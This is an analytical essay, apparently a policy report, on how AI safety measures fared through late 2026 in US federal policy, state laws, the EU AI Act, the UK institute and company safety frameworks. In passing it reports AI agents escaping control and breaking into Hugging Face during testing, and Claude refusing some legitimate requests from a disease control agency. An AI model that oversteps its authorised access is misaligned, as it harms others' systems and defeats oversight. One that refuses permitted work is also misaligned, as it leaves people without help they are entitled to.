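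Companies still had reasons to accept. Axios reported in May that the leading ones were cooperating partly to avoid more drastic measures. The clause against licensing also establishes only that nothing in that section of the order authorises such a requirement. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that thirteen days after the signing, the government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5. A developer who saw that might reasonably doubt how voluntary the government's requests were.

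### What happened to CAISI

CAISI, the government's AI-testing centre, lost its leaders, its public voice and much of its standing even as the government took a new interest in testing. In April 2026 the White House forced its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his arrival. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

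In May the White House told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the new order. That order puts the Treasury and the security agencies in charge and only requires them to consult the Commerce Department. A national security memo issued the same month also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. When Axios' *AI+ Government* asked why the centre had no role in the order, a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer.

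Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But the people who spoke to the Journal described a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and were annoyed that the order seemed to assign a new group to do CAISI's job. OpenAI sided with CAISI, praising the quality of its tests and asking for it to have more resources. The company's reasons may have been self-interested, since developers might prefer a familiar civilian tester to security officials who could judge a model risky and slow its deployment.

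The halt was almost complete, but in July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and that its safeguards were too weak to stop it from helping people develop cyberattacks. The assessment was useful to anyone thinking of running the model, and it shows that the centre could describe a cyber risk in general terms without teaching people how to cause harm. This weakens the argument that every assessment had to be secret. The exception again concerned a Chinese model, but one example can't establish that officials suppressed findings about American ones.

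Four days later news broke that the centre's next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months without a public explanation (Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST has since served as acting director. In August Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped publishing reports on AI systems. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent.

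By November, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its independence was in doubt too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The evidence for this request is two anonymous accounts, but the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) also describes critics' fear that the executive branch might alter or mute findings out of deference to the technology industry.

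Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The centre may have had little independence to lose anyway, since its place in the Commerce Department had not protected its director, and in June it lost out to officials with more influence in the White House. A president who receives its warnings directly is also more likely to act on them.

The weakness of this argument is that the centre reports to the president only informally, which makes it easier to hide an unwelcome result. A formal duty to report would leave records that Congress could ask for, and could be combined with a duty to publish. If the argument is right, the centre should soon get a larger budget and a permanent director, and some of its work should be public again. If none of that happens, the centre's closeness to the president will have given the president control over it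 without bringing these benefits.

The centre's official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, mentions almost none of this trouble and lists tasks close to those of 2025. They still include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of risks to national security. The page's examples of these risks are cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, but not loss of human control, which Biden's order named. The centre kept much of its function when Lutnick changed its name in 2025, then lost its public function a year later without another change of name. What such a body tests, who leads it and who sees the results are therefore more useful to track than its name or official description.

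### A hidden framework and a public accord

The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for giving the government early access to frontier models (Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026)). They finalised it in August, but on 10 September CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it. Test questions should stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass. There is less reason to withhold what companies agree to do or what happens when a model does badly. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the framework works or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

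In late September, after a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped their makers' control, Trump changed approach and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Accord is a single page, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". On the day of the signing, he also ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why the testing centre has a third name. He then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

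In the Accord, each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, both for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, an outside auditor would check it independently, and a board committee would receive their reports. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

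The Accord covers more risks than the June order, adding alignment and biological and chemical threats to cyberattacks. But the government promises to do very little. The administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, AP reports. An AI developer can also limit an outside evaluator's access or stop using the evaluator. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would play if companies were also hiring their own testers. Perhaps the government should check those testers' work, but an understaffed centre with $10 million a year would struggle to do that for six companies.

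On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim" to have completed a board committee review of its compliance. These details come from a Reuters report in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

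Deadlines are an improvement because they make it possible to see whether a company has kept its promise. Semafor's report, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), says the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, but also calls the Accord nonbinding. A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no penalty under the Accord. The administration's own agencies have also missed deadlines set by earlier executive orders, including one for a state AI law review that the administration badly wanted, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April. Hiring an auditor by December 31 is also easier than giving the auditor full access and acting on its findings.

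### How much survived

Little of Biden's policy survived in the form he gave it. Trump abolished the compulsory reports but kept the voluntary testing, which put little burden on companies and which some of them wanted. This is worrying because reluctant firms can now opt out. Anthropic chose to reveal the abilities of Mythos. A less candid developer with a similar model would have had to report its tests for software exploits under Biden's order, but can stay silent under Trump's. However, Biden's rules relied largely on tests that the companies ran themselves, so a firm could have reported tests that were too easy.

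Repeal, staff turnover and a change of purpose all occurred within two years, as the pessimistic view predicted. That view was less accurate about what followed. About 16 months after rejecting compulsory reports as a burden, the new administration was asking for early access to models, and some of its officials had considered something close to licensing. Its hostility to regulation therefore did not extend to every form of testing.

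This is somewhat encouraging for people who favour adapting to the government of the day, but protection against dangers other than cyberattacks improved much less. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the policy in June as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly. The Accord later broadened the scope, but only through the companies' own promises.

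One change of president is also a small sample. Biden's order was less than 15 months old when Trump revoked it, so companies and agencies had little time to come to depend on it. An older measure might have had more defenders. It is hard to separate the effect of a Republican victory from the effect of Trump's own way of making decisions, such as his ability to cancel a signing ceremony after one phone call.

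The safety measures the administration has introduced since April 2026 are about as easy to undo as those it repealed. The testing framework rests on an executive order, the Accord depends on the goodwill of six companies, and the centre's new reporting line is based on an informal request. Trump or his successor could end all of them without asking Congress.

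## Do laws last longer than executive measures?

Repealing a law takes more people than revoking an executive order, so many supporters of AI safety prefer laws. Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support this preference, but legislators delayed or replaced several AI laws before they took effect, and Britain's testing institute has survived a change of government even though it has no statutory basis.

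### Why some policies last

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) offers one explanation of *policy durability* (how well a measure survives a change in who governs). Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when more independent actors have to consent, especially if they want different things. Repealing a federal statute usually takes as many votes as passing one, so the obstacles that make an AI safety law hard to pass would also protect it from repeal.

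Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) shows that this protection is often not enough. He followed major American reforms in the years after Congress passed them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 let airlines choose their own fares and routes, and abolished the board that had controlled both. New airlines entered the market, and older ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to recreate the board and make the airlines write off those investments. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks to pay for lower rates, but Congress gradually restored many of them because the groups that wanted them still had lobbyists and allies in Congress. Both reforms were statutes, so the number of votes needed for repeal can't explain why deregulation lasted better.

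An AI safety law that prevents an accident benefits people who will never know it helped them, so they are unlikely to campaign for it. Auditors who earn a living from the law would be more reliable defenders, as would companies that have already paid to comply and don't want rivals to avoid the expense.

Supporters can also build protection into an agency's design. Terry Moe argues in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that a group in power favours *insulation* because it may later lose that power. Insulation includes fixed terms, detailed mandates and deadlines that later leaders can't easily ignore. But opponents often have enough votes to demand something in return for letting a bill pass, and they may ask for slow procedures or weak powers. The resulting agency can be hard to abolish and still do its job badly. Detailed mandates for AI are also hard to update when the technology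 changes.

David Lewis used the government's official manual to trace federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and reported in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62 per cent of them had ended by 1997. The risk was higher when political opponents of an agency's founders came to power. Herbert Kaufman had found in 1976 that 148 of 175 federal organisations from 1923 still existed fifty years later, which encouraged a belief that agencies are almost immortal, but his method missed any agency that both appeared and disappeared between those dates.

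In later work, Lewis found that agencies insulated from presidential control lasted longer than others. He and William Howell studied 425 agencies from roughly the same period and found that those created by executive action were less insulated than those created by legislation. These findings suggest that an agency founded by a president alone is more vulnerable to termination. They don't prove that insulation causes survival, since Congress may insulate the agencies that already have the strongest support. Survival is also weak evidence that an agency still does its original work.

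### Three state laws

California's SB 53 was the first American law specifically on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law makes leading developers publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. It also extends whistleblower protections.

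New York's RAISE Act changed more before it was final. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's, requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. New York's deadline for incident reports is 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million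 per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. It is the only one of the three state laws that requires developers to use outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. California's legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's legislators also dropped one after fierce opposition.

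CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York or Illinois requires this. Their modest requirements probably help these laws survive, because companies would gain little from repeal, but the laws also protect the public less than a stricter law would.

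There are signs of the kind of support Patashnik describes. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it endorsed SB 53 and asked California to strengthen it, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. The request came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so embarrassment may explain it better than the money OpenAI had spent on complying.

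Colorado's AI Act never gained such defenders. It was also a statute, but it covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it affected many more businesses. Governor Jared Polis had "reservations" when he signed it in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). By 2025 he supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Colorado's legislators postponed the Act's start to June 2026, then replaced the Act in May. Businesses therefore never had to comply with it and had no investment in it to protect.

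### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress came closest to preempting state AI laws in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill. The bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, so opponents could not use the filibuster to protect the states. Even so, senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

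Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened some states' broadband grants, but Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement asserting that federal regulation already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, the civil liberties group, answered that the commission has no power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes all these moves as attempts to override state laws without a statute. By the end of November, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the commission's theory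 had led to a court ruling.

A draft House bill that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte published in June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. One of them was Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own bill the White House had helped to defeat. Keith quotes him as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

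In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

After the midterms, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Under her outline of 19 November, it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, making the federal rule a minimum. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stronger. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. WilmerHale considers broad preemption unlikely in the new Congress, partly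 because Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the responsible Senate committee, has opposed it.

Federal pressure therefore did the most damage to measures that had not yet taken effect. Utah's bill failed, and Colorado replaced its Act before businesses had to comply with it. SB 53 was already in force when most of the pressure came.

### The case for one national rule

One serious argument for preemption is that state rules can contradict each other. Schruers, whose trade association CCIA represents technology companies, gives the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data that sites could use to do it. States may also define AI products differently. He expects some services to leave states where compliance is too difficult.

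CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, which no independent estimate supports. CCIA also counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but this figure covers every kind of AI law. The three laws on advanced models have similar requirements and mostly affect very large developers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the RAISE Act as harmonising with California's law rather than adding to a patchwork.

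The case for federal preemption is better for catastrophic risks if it rests on the federal government's unique resources. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that only the federal government has classified intelligence, expertise in weapons of mass destruction and secure computers for testing models. OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the common parts of the three state laws into national law, add federal testing and then preempt state rules on the same risks. On paper, this would be stricter than SB 53 because developers would need yearly outside audits.

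Some defenders of state authority partly agree. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state control over matters such as fraud and children's safety. The National Governors Association took a similar position in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This could make state laws on advanced models easier to preempt than other state AI laws, because many state politicians would give them up for a good federal law. A later Congress could then weaken the federal law but leave its ban on state rules in place. Trahan's minimum standard would avoid this, but companies would still have to follow several sets of rules.

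### Why the European law partly held

No single leader can revoke the European Union's AI Act, because changing it requires the agreement of many actors, which Tsebelis calls veto players. The European Commission must propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must approve it.

The Act's duties begin in stages. Those for makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, were due to begin the same day. But in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed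 the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

Both sets of duties had the same legal form, so the difference must have another cause. Pressure to loosen the Act was strong. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, records that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in its rollout and that the Trump administration lobbied against carrying it out. Chatham House adds industry pressure and worry about European growth. There was also a practical reason for delay, because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and companies would have faced duties without clear instructions for meeting them. A legislator could vote to postpone for that reason without being hostile to the law.

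The general-purpose duties were better placed to last. They fell on fewer companies, and most of the largest had already agreed to follow a code of practice that explained how to comply. The Commission enforces these duties itself, so they don't depend on 27 governments setting up their own regulators. France had fought the general-purpose rules in 2023, partly to protect the French AI company Mistral. After the duties took effect, opponents would have had to get existing rules removed.

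Measures that had never become law did worse. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have helped people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The withdrawal needed no vote in Parliament.

Postponement is also easier to pass than repeal. Politicians can support it and still claim to favour the rule, but opponents then have until the new deadline to ask for more delay. The Commission has had only four months to use its new powers over general-purpose models. A large fine against an American company would test those powers much more severely than anything so far, because the American government might retaliate.

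### The British institute and the summits

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a safety body can survive a change of government without a statute. The institute is part of a government department, and ministers could close it without asking Parliament. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up as a taskforce in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. It is also much better funded than the US testing centre.

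The institute may have lasted partly because it poses little threat to anyone. It can't stop a release or compel a company to hand over a model, so companies have little reason to lobby against it. It also benefits ministers, because engineers who test models can advise on security threats and on where AI might be useful. This fits Patashnik's argument that a policy lasts if powerful people benefit from it.

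A statute would also add less protection in Britain than in America, because a prime minister with a majority in Parliament can usually repeal one. The Audit Commission, which checked the accounts of English councils, was set up by statute. Ministers announced in 2010 that they would abolish it, and its statutory basis delayed its closure until 2015. A delay of nearly five years would be valuable in a field that moves as fast as AI.

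In February 2025 the government renamed the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although its 2023 plans had included bias and misinformation. People who worry mainly about catastrophes may find this narrower focus useful. Labour has kept delaying the AI law it promised, so the institute still relies on companies' consent. The institute has survived a change of governing party, but no government has yet wanted to abolish it.

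The international summits that Britain started in 2023 changed much more than the institute did. The first focused on safety, and at the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Paris summit of February 2025 was mainly about economic opportunity and investment, and Britain and the United States both refused to sign its statement. In June 2025, the G7 group of large democracies issued a statement on AI that, as Kraus notes, did not contain the word "safety". India called the 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

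Trump's election only partly explains this, since France had begun planning the Paris summit before he won. Each host chose the agenda for its own summit, and no treaty required it to continue the previous summit's work. France wanted investment and had an AI company to promote, so it had little reason to organise another summit about the dangers of AI.

Yet the main promise made in Seoul lasted after the summits stopped focusing on safety. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including the three state laws, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. All nine include a safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. The summit was not the only cause, because some companies had written such frameworks before Seoul, but the voluntary promise helped to establish a practice that legislators could later make compulsory.

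### What a statute cannot secure

The main cases suggest that a measure's stage matters as well as its legal form.

| Measure | Legal form | Had its duties or work begun? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | Yes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Statute | No | Narrowed, due to begin in January 2027 |
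| Colorado's AI Act | Statute | No | Replaced by a weaker law |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Statute | Yes | In force |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Statute | No | Mostly postponed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | Yes | Operating with a narrower focus |

The statutory duties that had already begun survived, while legislators changed those that had not. Biden's order had also begun early, but without a statute this did not protect it from a hostile president. These are only seven cases, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Less demanding duties also tend to begin sooner, so the early ones may have survived partly because they were easier to meet. It would still be sensible for supporters of a new law to let its easier duties begin quickly, rather than delaying every duty until after the next election.

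Even a law that survives may not cover the event people most wanted it to prevent. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the narrower law was a mistake. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models, and the company has since asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing.

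Enforcement also depends on whether officials choose to act. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes this as a possible breach of SB 53.

Two months later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI, but over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). General laws like this can cover dangers that legislators didn't foresee, though a court has yet to decide whether this one does. Bonta sued even though AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped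 turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Another attorney general might have given more weight to the state's finances.

Officials must also put a law into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists choices that California still has to make, such as how detailed a company's framework must be and how to sort incident reports. Making these choices takes people who understand advanced models, and AI companies want to hire them too. Since working on the paper, one co-author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has gone to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI.

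Congress decides an office's funding separately from the law that creates it. It stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so the office has existed only on paper for three decades. An AI testing centre could end up the same way. OpenAI asks Congress to establish the US centre in law and fund it adequately, and then to make its tests compulsory before the most capable models are released. But if the centre lacked the staff to finish a test by the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A hostile Congress could then make the test meaningless by cutting the centre's budget, without changing the law.

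## Can AI companies keep their safety policies under pressure?

A company can adopt or drop a safety policy without waiting for a legislature. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. The same week, it refused a demand from the Pentagon, risking billions of dollars in revenue. The two decisions concerned different policies, and there is no evidence that they were connected.

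### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and tests its models for signs of them. If a model has one of these abilities, the company must have certain protections in place before developing or deploying the model further. These usually include security against theft of the model weights and safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

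Anthropic calls its thresholds AI Safety Levels, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI rates risks as High or Critical. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* says all three companies have clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and rules on what they must document.

A company's safety framework can change the terms of a model's release without preventing it, as happened with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. Two days later, the company began releasing Astra but limited its full cyber abilities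 to a small group of testers.

An AI company chooses the thresholds in its own safety framework, writes the tests and judges the results. Its leaders can also amend the framework, usually with the board's approval. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its framework, but has much less power over one that openly adopts a weaker framework first.

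### Why a promise its maker can rewrite is weak

A promise is credible if its maker will still want to keep it when that means giving something up, or will lose something by breaking it. A company gives up little by promising restraint over a model that nobody has built. Once the model exists, the company has spent heavily on it, customers are waiting, and the people who made the promise can rewrite it.

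Reputation gives a company some reason to keep its safety policy, since employees may have joined because of the policy and customers may have chosen the company for its caution. But a company probably loses less goodwill by amending a rule some months before it applies than by breaking it openly.

Companies need some freedom to amend their frameworks, because tests go out of date and new dangers appear. Axios reported in August 2026, for example, that after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules. A sensible framework would make rules harder to loosen than to tighten, for example by requiring someone outside the company to consent to loosening them.

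*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* proposes a stronger form of precommitment. Companies would file plans with a public registry, stating what they would do in particular emergencies and what resources they would commit. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. This would discourage "cheap talk", meaning promises that companies can make without giving anything up and are unlikely to keep. Companies with good plans could get access to public computing power or become eligible for government contracts. The contracts would work as a reward only while the officials awarding them wanted companies to have such plans.

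### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks specify in advance when a company may relax its requirements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic has also said that it could lower required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* considers such clauses usefully transparent, but points out that they relax a commitment without reducing the harm.

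The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is fairly persuasive when the danger is a model explaining how to exploit a software flaw. It is much less persuasive for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled model adds another chance of an accident, whatever the first one does.

The least careful company can also lead the others to weaken their rules. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 34 per cent, and that would give the company grounds to relax its own rules. If it does, other companies may use its decision to justify relaxing theirs.

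Uncertainty about what others will do also harms cooperation. The same paper describes climate cooperation experiments in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a disaster. When they did not know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI companies face a similar problem because they disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are and don't know how their rivals would respond to an alarming test result.

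### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published Risk Reports and on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for improving its protections.

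Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by careful developers could make the world less safe. If other developers carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to implement some of the strongest protections, and said that federal action on AI safety had been slow.

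Transformer's headline about the change was "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found the change understandable. But he worried that with no fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

The new condition also removes the pledge from the situation where it mattered most. A company with a long lead loses little by pausing and might do so without having promised to. In a close race it has much more to lose, so it is less likely to pause unless a promise binds it. Anthropic could fairly reply that it would have broken the old promise in a close race anyway, and that an honest weak policy is better than a strict one nobody believes. If that is true, the strict policy offered less protection than it seemed to.

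This partly supports the pessimistic view that company safety measures weaken when government measures do. Anthropic's main reason for the change would have been much weaker if a law had bound every developer. But competition was a more direct cause than the lack of such a law.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is a federal court ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

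Anthropic's terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could select and attack a target without human involvement. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce the limits.

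In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

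Relations with the Pentagon worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's part in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Defence officials took the question as a sign that Anthropic might object during a mission. Amodei told them the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

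Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

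Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying it, sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close here".

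Rivals were ready to take Anthropic's place. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI said its deal respected similar limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that its terms restricted the military any more than existing law did. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's protections "safety theater". Anthropic's refusal could keep only its own models out of the disputed uses.

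The refusal was also expensive. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. In an estimate made for a lawsuit, the company said the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but the court suspended them before they had taken full effect.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses the military may make of a product. On this view, Anthropic, a private company, was asking for a veto over government decisions. Voters chose the president to command the armed forces, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but nobody elected Amodei. The law already limits surveillance and the use of weapons, and the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic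 as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

The practical argument is that officers and company lawyers may disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and a commander can't wait for them to settle it. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Officials also worried that Claude might refuse a task when lives depended on it. They pointed to the federal disease control agency, where the model had refused some requests in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the episode shows that safety training can obstruct legitimate work.

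These are good reasons for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but not for it to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in non-military work.

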